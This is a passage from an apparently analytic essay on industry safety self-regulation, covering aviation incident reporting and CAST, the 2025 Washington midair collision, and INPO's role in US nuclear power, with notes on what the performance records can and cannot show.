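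NASA credits the reports with contributing to several lasting changes, including the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. The reports are less useful for measuring how common a danger is. NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify them, and nobody knows what share of events people report. The penalty waiver probably skews the database too, since a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has more to gain from filing than one who has noticed a confusing chart. Reports about an airport may rise because it has become more dangerous or because pilots have become more willing to file them.

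### Airline programmes and pooled data

Because NASA removes names, an airline can't use an ASRS report to find the crew, ask them what happened or retrain them. From the late 1990s the FAA therefore added programmes inside the airlines. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an employee reports to a committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually the union. The committee accepts the report unless it involves a crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for safety. The members then agree on a remedy, often training, instead of punishment.

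FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes an airline crew that landed on a taxiway instead of the runway in 2017, at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported the mistake themselves and explained that they could see only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. Without the report, an inspector investigating the violation would probably have found the cause eventually, but other crews might have landed there first.

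Employees can report only what they notice, so airlines also run Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programs, which collect data from the recorders on ordinary flights and search them for events such as steep descents or late braking. The FAA has promised not to use these data against pilots or airlines except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. In 1996, Congress also let the agency withhold voluntarily supplied safety information from the public, so that airlines could share it without newspapers publishing it or competitors using it in advertisements.

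The bodies that use this information were formed in response to 13 major fatal accidents at US airlines between July 1994 and January 1997, in which 841 people died. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. That year the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue it. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its method in AeroSafety World (2007).

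CAST began with the deadliest kinds of accident. The first was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, as on TWA 514. One team took ten well-documented crashes, reconstructed each as a chain of events, and looked for measures that could have broken the chain at each point. It identified 106 possible measures and scored their likely effectiveness. A second team assessed whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public, and whether it would need lengthy rule-making. CAST combined the best measures into a few projects, then moved on to landing accidents (192 more possible measures) and loss of control (292 more).

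A permanent group of analysts then ranked the projects. They took the serious accidents of 1987 to 1996, weighted each by severity, and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident. CAST adopted only projects that gave a good return for their cost. By October 2007 it had completed 40 of 65 projects.

Members joined voluntarily, but they sent senior officials who could commit their organisations, and CAST expected every member to support what the group had agreed. Nobody could pass on another member's sensitive data without permission. The FAA also applied some outside pressure through its inspectors, who check whether airlines have considered the risks that CAST identifies and can increase surveillance of those that have not. Since March 2018 the FAA has required every scheduled US airline to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards,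 reducing them and checking that the remedies work.

Each airline has data only on its own flights, so the FAA and the industry created the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) around 2007 to combine their data. By 2018 its members included 46 scheduled airlines, and its data came from operators that accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations.

CAST had nearly eliminated controlled flight into terrain on US passenger flights through systems that warn pilots of approaching ground, but pilots reported that these systems sometimes gave false warnings. A crew that hears too many false warnings may ignore a real one. ASIAS analysts used the pooled data to work out what triggered the false warnings, CAST adopted two remedies, and reports of the problem fell.

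### How much of the improvement belongs to the programmes

FAA (2018) states that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". NHTSA (2016), a US road safety agency document on lessons from aviation, divides the credit in the same way. People often quote the figure as CAST's achievement, but the FAA claims less than that, even though it helped found CAST and has an interest in its reputation.

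Other counts from the period show smaller falls. The Transportation Department's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* (2007) reported that the government had missed its 80% goal, and an Arkansas Online report (2007) gave a similar figure measured by departures.

| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 83% (FAA) | Fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 |
| 73% (AeroSafety World) | CAST's estimate of the fatality risk its projects removed | Judged against past accidents, up to September 2007 |
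| About 65% (Arkansas Online) | Fatal accidents per departure | 1997 to 2007 |
| 63% (*Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met*) | Fatal accidents | Average of 1994–1996 to average of the three years to 2007 |

The 73% is an estimate based on past accidents rather than a count of crashes. If an accident killed 100 people and the analysts thought a new warning system would have had an 80% chance of preventing it, they could treat most of that accident's risk as gone. The method's strength is that it credits only CAST's projects, but it depends on the judgement of people who helped to design those projects. It also assumes that future accidents will resemble past ones.

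Counts of real accidents have a different weakness, which is that they are small. The Transportation Department's baseline was six fatal accidents a year, and by 2007 the average was two. Deaths fell further, by 89%, from 266 a year to 28. The baseline years also included the run of crashes that had caused the alarm, and after three unusually bad years the next ten would probably have been better even if nobody had done anything.

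Flying was already getting safer, too. Werfelman (2024) reports a study by US researchers that found a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight had roughly halved every decade for five decades. The Flight Safety Foundation puts the worldwide risk at one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977, one per 1.3 million in 1988–1997, and one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017.

If US risk would have halved between 1998 and 2008 anyway, it would have ended at 50% of its starting level. The 83% fall left it at 17%, about a third of that. CAST and everything else new in those years would then account for a further fall of about two-thirds, which is still large. This rough estimate is not conclusive, because it combines a worldwide trend with a US figure, and the trend itself includes the effects of earlier reporting systems.

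AVweb's *Airlines Show Dramatic Safety Improvement* attributes the improvement partly to better technology, improved ground-proximity warnings and safer cockpit procedures. Their effects are hard to separate from CAST's, because CAST promoted some of them. The FAA also required ground-proximity warning systems, so CAST and the regulation share the credit for those. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry consortia as key to better safety in aviation and nuclear power. That seems fair for aviation, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the consortia improved safety without the regulator.

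The later record is also encouraging. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without an accident that killed more than one person.

### The collision near Washington

CAST had first addressed the kinds of accidents that killed the most people. It left midair collisions, which had caused far fewer deaths, to a team that dealt with the remaining risks. On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a night training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

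The helicopter was flying along Route 4, which the FAA had charted beside the Potomac River and under the approach to runway 33. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could be as little as 75 feet below a landing aircraft, and closer if either strayed slightly. On the night of the accident, the helicopter was above that limit, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Controllers relied on pilots to see and avoid one another. The helicopter crew had told the controller that they could see the jet, but the NTSB found no sign that they knew they were about to hit it.

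The danger was foreseeable. In March 2025 the NTSB announced that it had found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came close to each other at the airport, during 944,179 commercial operations (Michigan Public, 2025). "Close" meant less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically, according to Axios' *NTSB "urgently" recommends permanent helicopter traffic restrictions near DCA* (2025). In 85 cases, or about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

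Most of the 15,214 were probably not near misses in the usual sense, since aircraft whose pilots can see each other may legally pass at such distances. But they showed how heavily the airport depended on pilots' eyesight, and the 85 are hard to dismiss. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by the NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), set out the evidence that existed before the crash and what happened to it.

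| Source of data | What it recorded near the airport | What happened to it before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline ASAP programmes, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters | Airlines reviewed reports from their own pilots |
| FAA software that flags risky encounters, October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 close encounters a month | ASIAS could obtain the data but did not actively monitor them |
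| Alerts from aircraft collision-avoidance systems, picked up on the ground, April 2023 to March 2025 (partly after the crash) | About 15 a month | ASIAS could obtain the data but did not actively monitor them |
| FAA radar archive, January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA had not used it to track close encounters |

The 85 pilot reports are not the 85 closest encounters in the March count. The match is a coincidence.

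Controllers at the tower had also filed 520 reports through their own protected programme between 2011 and 2023, about 40 a year. The NTSB concluded that limited access to these data, and limited use of them, had made it harder for government and industry to recognise the danger. Homendy's account shows several ways this happened.

Neither the Army nor PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, saw the data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, did not ask the FAA for data, and had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight recordings. Its brigade safety manager knew of no Army pilot who had reported a near collision in the area. ASIAS could therefore cover 99% of US commercial airline operations and still lack the helicopter's data on every encounter. PSA was a member of ASIAS but had no access to the FAA's radar and proximity data.

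Other data reached the right agency, the FAA, but its reviewers missed their significance. The FAA's software produced 874 preliminary reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. Reviewers mainly checked whether someone had broken a rule, and the rules at this airport allowed what was happening. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or notice a trend.

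Helicopter operators often didn't know they had been in a close call. A jet's crew may get an alert to climb from its collision-avoidance system, while the crew of a helicopter without such a system gets no alert. The FAA had no established process for informing helicopter operators afterwards. When one operator learned that its helicopters were setting off these alerts, it changed its procedures.

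The FAA's clearest failure was not acting on controllers' proposals, a problem that had little to do with data. A near collision in the same area in 2013 led a working group of tower controllers to propose moving Route 4 or removing the section beside the airport. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA did not adopt it. They also asked the agency to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but it refused because "hotspot" was a term for movements on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of the route chart, but the agency could not produce a record of one.

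The formal finding of cause in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the FAA's placement of the route and its failures to review the routes and the available data and to act on recommendations. It lists the absence of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. This distinction seems right, because the people who knew the airspace best had already identified the danger and suggested the remedy, although better sharing would have made the danger harder to overlook.

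Before TWA 514, a warning had stayed inside one airline. Fifty years later, warnings came from many sources, but only the FAA could address them all by redrawing a chart. It removed the section of Route 4 on March 14, 2025, six weeks after the 2025 crash. The FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety. An airline that ignores a risk found by CAST or ASIAS may face extra inspections, but the controllers who wanted Route 4 moved had no comparable way to pressure the FAA. Some former and retiring staff also told investigators that they had feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, even though the agency had promised to protect people who used its reporting system.

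The NTSB has less power than its prominence suggests. For years it had urged the FAA to require more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The FAA replied in November 2024, about two months before the collision, that existing requirements were adequate. The NTSB's simulations indicated that a system using this equipment could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The crew received a warning only about 20 seconds before impact, and it did not indicate where the helicopter was.

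The NTSB made 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). Several concern how data is handled. The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell everyone involved when one occurs. It also wants the Army to start monitoring flight data from its helicopters. The FAA (2026) announced a reorganisation that would replace separate offices' safety measures with one agency-wide system.

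The Army's own investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", as Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reported in October. In November, Senator Ted Cruz announced a deal on a stalled safety bill, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). The bill would require ADS-B In on aircraft that must already broadcast their position. Congress had not passed it by early December, and negotiators were still working on the rules for military aircraft. The Army had planned to resume helicopter training near the airport in December but postponed it after lawmakers and the NTSB objected, as AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reports.

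## Nuclear power: licences, material controls and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear power has two chokepoints, which guard against different dangers. The first is the operating licence that every commercial power reactor in the United States needs from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can also order a plant to shut down. The country has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, which generate about 20% of its electricity (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A utility can't move a reactor abroad to escape a strict regulator, so c is close to 1 and s is close to 0, as with airliners.

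The second chokepoint is the production of material for bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Bombs can also use plutonium, which forms inside reactors and can be separated from used fuel in a reprocessing plant. A country that wants to make its own bomb material has to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and both take large, specialised plants.

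### Watching the fuel

A plant that makes fuel for civilian reactors can also make material for weapons. Enriching uranium to 4.5% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These inspections and the accounting behind them are called safeguards. Inspectors check a country's records against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

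The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity | Aim for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within about a month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within about a month |
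| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within about a year |

These amounts are small compared with what a large plant handles. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors can't rely on the accounts alone. They also have no power to stop a diversion, only to report it early enough for governments to respond.

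The best-known failure was in Iraq, and it had little to do with measurement. Iraq had joined the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting. Because the earlier inspections covered only what Iraq declared, c was much lower than it had appeared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places.

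Reactor owners and national regulators are responsible for making reactors safe to run, which safeguards don't do. In the United States, an industry body has shared that responsibility since 1979.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor held too much water, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

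The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the shift supervisor worked out the problem in time to prevent damage. As Devanney, a blogger and critic of nuclear regulation, points out, nobody told the rest of the industry. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had urged the company to warn operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. Aviation had seen a similar failure less than five years before the Three Mile Island accident, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain after another airline had warned only its own pilots about the same approach.

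The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, without waiting for a law. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter had appointed to investigate the accident, suggested that INPO could be the right body to set standards and evaluate plants. Its first head was Dennis Wilkinson, who had commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine.

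The utilities had financial reasons to care about one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, every reactor owner has to contribute. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the companies realise they were in effect each other's insurers. They also expected regulators and the public to treat any accident as evidence against all of them.

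### How INPO works

INPO describes its methods in its own chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. When it wrote the chapter, it had 22 members, including every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. The members pay most of its budget of about $110 million a year, and their chief executives fill most of its board. About 375 people work there, some on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. INPO expected to borrow about 650 more for short assignments in 2025.

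These borrowed experts make peer review possible. A team of about 18 to 25 people, many from other companies' plants, examines operations, maintenance, training, fire protection and other areas. It watches crews handle simulated emergencies and compares what it finds with standards that INPO and its members wrote together. These full reviews alternate with visits by a smaller team, so each plant gets a visit roughly every two years. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored performance data between visits.

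The NRC inspects whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO's reviewers look for excellence and can criticise a plant that breaks no rule. In the NRC's transcript of a conference session, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a senior NRC official says that INPO has sometimes noticed a plant's decline before the NRC did.

Several things give INPO's findings weight:

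- **Ratings.** The team gives each plant an overall score from 1, the best, to 5, and presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person. INPO keeps the results confidential.
- **Insurance.** INPO's members have authorised it to give its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own collectively. A poor evaluation can raise a plant's premiums.
- **Escalation.** If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can go to its chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend its membership.

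INPO membership is voluntary, but Devanney thinks a US plant would find it almost impossible to get insurance without it. Suspension is therefore a more serious penalty than it sounds, because the insurer gives membership much of the force of a licence.

INPO also runs the channel for sharing event reports that was missing before Three Mile Island. According to an early NRC document, utilities needed a shared channel because US plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, and screening them all would have been a heavy burden for any single company. Members now enter events and equipment failures into INPO's database, the most urgent within six business days. INPO's analysts look for patterns and send out reports at four levels. Only the top two levels carry recommendations. Members must act on these, and reviewers check at the next visit whether they did.

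INPO's approach is stricter than NASA's aviation reporting system, which can't make anyone act on its alerts. But INPO depends on companies to report on themselves, while NASA receives reports directly from individuals.

Accreditation of training is INPO's most direct link to the law. An accrediting board reviews each plant's training programmes every six years, and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. INPO's Jeff Place says in an interview by Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that five members sit on each case, three of them from outside the utilities. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way to meet its training rule, and checks the accreditation process every year.

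A written agreement governs the rest of the relationship between INPO and the NRC. INPO gives the NRC some of its data so that plants don't have to report everything twice, and NRC staff may observe evaluations if the plant's owner agrees. If INPO learns of something that the law requires a plant to report, it tells the company first, then makes sure the NRC hears of any violation the company has failed to report. Confidentiality therefore offers limited protection, as it does at NASA, which passes on reports of crimes and accidents.

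The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 led operators elsewhere to set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, which also covers plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. WANO has a harder task than INPO because its members answer to many governments, and no single regulator or insurer backs it. INPO reports that US export controls have reduced what it can share abroad, and Place says that several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine. WANO's chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, told its general meeting in autumn 2026 that operators would have to learn faster as nuclear power expands (World Nuclear News, *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth*, 2026).

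### Peach Bottom, 1987–88

INPO alone could not bring about lasting improvement at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It had criticised the plant for years and taken its concerns to the company's executives. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, reading magazines and playing video games in the control room.

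The company's recovery plan concentrated on the control-room staff, but INPO thought the main fault lay with the executives. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a letter and a report calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and blaming senior management. The company's directors saw the criticism, and it soon became public. Within a few months the company had replaced both its chairman and its president. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, two years after the shutdown.

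INPO's private criticism had failed while the reactors were running and earning money, but it worked once the NRC had closed the plant, because the directors needed a credible recovery plan before it could reopen. The NRC could keep the reactors shut, but it was in a weaker position to tell a private company to replace its chief executive. A letter from an organisation run by other utilities was harder to dismiss as the complaint of regulators who didn't understand the business.

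### Why the companies put up with it

The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the belief that an accident at one plant would hurt every company that owned a reactor. A careless utility therefore endangered other utilities' investments, which gave them a reason to interfere.

Rees didn't think fear was enough. INPO also created a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves, borrowing much of it from the nuclear navy, where many of INPO's early leaders had served. It enforced this idea through peer pressure among executives. Rees describes closed meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company's plants had scored. None of them wanted to be near the bottom in front of people whose respect they valued.

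It also helped that the industry had only a few dozen companies, running similar machines, and that most were local monopolies, which lost no customers by teaching another utility to run its plant better. Rees considered the NRC's power essential, because it let INPO threaten a stubborn member with regulatory action as well as embarrassment. Peach Bottom fits this account well.

The book relies heavily on interviews with people in the industry, who had reasons to think well of INPO. It explains how INPO gained influence but can't establish how much safer the plants became as a result. The conditions it describes are still useful for judging the offshore oil industry's attempt to copy INPO, or the lessons that Simpson and colleagues draw from nuclear power for AI companies.

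### What the performance record can prove

US plants now run far more reliably than they did when INPO began. The table uses data from the US Energy Information Administration to show the average capacity factor, which is the share of its maximum possible output that a plant actually produces.

| Year | Average capacity factor | Main changes in the preceding decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 56% | Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO, both in 1979 |
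| 1990 | 66% | New NRC safety requirements, INPO reviews and accreditation |
| 2000 | 88% | NRC maintenance rule, closure of several troubled plants, first plant sales |
| 2010 | 91% | Many more sales, with larger companies running more of the plants |
| 2020 | 92% | Little further change |

The typical reactor also went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 to none in most years by the late 1990s. Workers' combined radiation dose per reactor fell by roughly 85% between 1980 and 2000.

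INPO's supporters credit it with much of this. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But INPO covered every US plant from the start, so nobody can compare members with similar plants outside it, the way Dobkin and colleagues compared states with and without precursor laws.

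Regulation is a rival explanation. After Three Mile Island the NRC required better instruments, training and emergency procedures. From 1996 it also enforced a rule requiring plants to monitor how well their maintenance worked. These measures overlapped with INPO's, and the two bodies often pushed for the same changes.

From 1999 utilities also sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared these reactors with the rest and attributed a 10% gain in operating performance to deregulation and consolidation. Most of the gain came from reactors spending less time shut down. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse at the sold plants and may have improved on some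 measures.

Sales can't explain most of the long rise, though, because the average capacity factor had already reached 78% in 1998, before the first sale. Some utilities may have improved their plants in the 1990s because they expected competition, and the closure of troubled plants raised the average without improving the others. Devanney, who rates INPO far above the NRC, attributes much of the increase in the 1980s to growing demand for electricity, which used up spare capacity.

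Owners also have a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour, a day's shutdown costs its owner almost $1 million in sales. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An owner in a competitive market would want to avoid such losses even if INPO didn't exist, though INPO may have shown owners how.

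High output also doesn't prove that a plant is safe. The United States has not had another core meltdown at a commercial plant since 1979, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By a standard statistical rule, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years. It is therefore still consistent with a meltdown about every 16 years across the country's 94 reactors. The smaller events that INPO and the NRC count are better evidence, as long as the plants find and report them.

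### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

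The industry already knew about this danger. Inspectors had found serious nozzle cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in early 2001, and that August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their own inspections. It wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its planned refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an earlier shutdown had strongly influenced the decision.

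FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections. Deposits of boric acid had covered parts of the lid for years, and staff had not removed them all or looked properly underneath. Juries later convicted two former employees of concealing this from the NRC. The company paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case. The plant stayed shut for two years.

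The hole probably grew for at least four years. INPO's reviewers visited the plant during that time and didn't find it. The case is hard to reconcile with the most optimistic reading of Rees. FirstEnergy had as much to lose from an accident as any other company, its executives attended the same meetings, and the warning from Oconee had reached everyone. But an accident was only a possibility, while an early shutdown would certainly have cost money. The desire to keep a reactor running encourages good maintenance when poor maintenance causes shutdowns, but it also discourages companies from looking for defects that can only be found by shutting down.

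INPO changed its methods afterwards. In 2003 it began special review visits to look for leaks and corrosion in the cooling systems of this type of reactor, and in 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture. It now examines safety culture in every evaluation. No repeat on this scale is known, but the NRC also tightened its inspection requirements, so this can't be credited to INPO alone.

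### Secrecy and candour

Residents near Davis-Besse could not read INPO's evaluations of the plant before the hole was found, and they still can't. Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project spent years trying to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish. Under its 2010 agreement with the NRC, INPO submits a sworn statement explaining why the material it hands over should be kept secret.

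INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly to reviewers only because they trust that the information will stay private and be used to improve the plant. This is plausible, because if a review could appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper, the plant's lawyers would want to sit in on the interviews. One commenter on Devanney's blog, who seems to have worked at a plant, wrote that staff tried hard to please INPO's inspectors but would fight the NRC when they thought it was wrong.

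Still, the argument is much stronger for interviews and detailed findings than for overall results. INPO aims by 2030 to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors to more significant ones. In its January 2025 chapter for the NRC, INPO said this was proving challenging. A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both may be true, but outsiders can't check without the figures. INPO could, for instance, publish plants' scores after ten years, which would let researchers test whether low-scoring plants went on to have more trouble. Executives would have less to fear from an old score, though some might still press reviewers to soften it.

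INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, said at the NRC's 2026 conference that INPO had not been very transparent with the NRC 13 years earlier, but now shares much more of its view of the industry with the regulator.

Secrecy matters more as the NRC does less of its own checking. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump told the agency to revise its reactor oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens", as an NRC staff paper notes. Maria Korsnick, head of the industry's trade association, said in May 2026 that the changes would cut routine inspections by 40%, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified the cuts by citing the industry's strong performance and safety culture. The NRC's ratings partly support him, since it placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's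 *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

Nuclear News reported that Nieh was working at INPO, on loan from a utility, when the president nominated him. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) adds that he plans to apply one of INPO's documents on organisational culture inside the NRC. His experience may help him judge how far to trust INPO, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to be sure that he is keeping enough distance from it. If the NRC inspects less because INPO inspects well, the public loses published inspection reports and gets none from INPO to replace them. The NRC may also be slower to notice another case like Peach Bottom, where INPO needed the agency's help.

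### The startups that have not joined

For decades, every nuclear plant owner belonged to INPO because the owners were all the same kind of company. That changed as technology startups began building small reactors with new designs. Camacho reported in April 2026 that Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new reactors that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

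| Company in the pilot | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | In the supplier programme |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier programme, possibly within the year |
| Aalo Atomics | Too early to commit fully |
| Deep Fission, Last Energy | No commitment, but possible |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply |

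The supplier programme did, however, include 11 reactor vendors, among them Westinghouse, GE Vernova Hitachi, NuScale, X-energy and TerraPower. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five.

The reluctant companies have some reasonable objections. INPO developed its standards for large conventional reactors with hundreds of staff, and some may make little sense for a reactor small enough to travel by lorry. Aalo's adviser told Camacho that the company first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee such reactors, and would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Startups also need to protect their designs from competitors, a concern the local monopolies of 1979 did not have. Devanney adds that the big utilities effectively control INPO and have little reason to welcome new rivals, and that a plant's dues are about as large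 as its liability insurance premium.

Place replied that human error and safety culture matter in any reactor, and that many of the pumps, turbines and other parts outside the reactor are similar. INPO has set up a committee to hear what newcomers need, and it has experience with a new type of reactor in China. The larger concern, which Rees described, is that a serious accident at a startup's reactor could turn the public against every nuclear plant, but a startup with no other reactors has much less to lose than a utility with a dozen.

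On July 21, 2026, INPO accepted TerraPower as an operating member. TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) describes it as the first advanced reactor company to be accepted. The company had started building its first plant, in Wyoming, in April, and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. TerraPower is the easier kind of newcomer for INPO because it is building a 345-megawatt power station under an NRC permit and will need trained operators and insurance, much as an established utility does.

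The pilot companies are moving faster, and can test their reactors under the Department of Energy's authority without an NRC licence. By July 4, four new designs had reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, according to the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Industry Accomplishment*. They included reactors from Antares, Valar and Aalo. POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) put the number at five by early November. Place told Gallier in January that INPO had not decided what role it would play at such reactors.

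At least some of these were brief tests at very low power, which are far less dangerous than running a commercial plant. The companies will find it harder to avoid INPO once they sell electricity. Any that apply for a licence under either of the NRC's two traditional sets of rules will have to meet the NRC's training requirement, which existing plants meet through INPO's accreditation. Insurers also use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. A company that takes a newer licensing route and finds another insurer could still stay out of INPO.

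## Chemicals and offshore oil: industry bodies with weaker sanctions

A chemical company could leave Responsible Care, its industry's safety programme, and still make and sell chemicals, whereas a utility in conflict with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may struggle to insure its reactor. Responsible Care therefore shows what an industry body can achieve mainly through persuasion and embarrassment. Because the programme never covered the whole industry, researchers can compare members with non-members, which they can't do with INPO.

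Responsible Care was a response to the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, when toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in India and killed thousands of people. Americans blamed chemical companies in general. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), made the programme a condition of membership.

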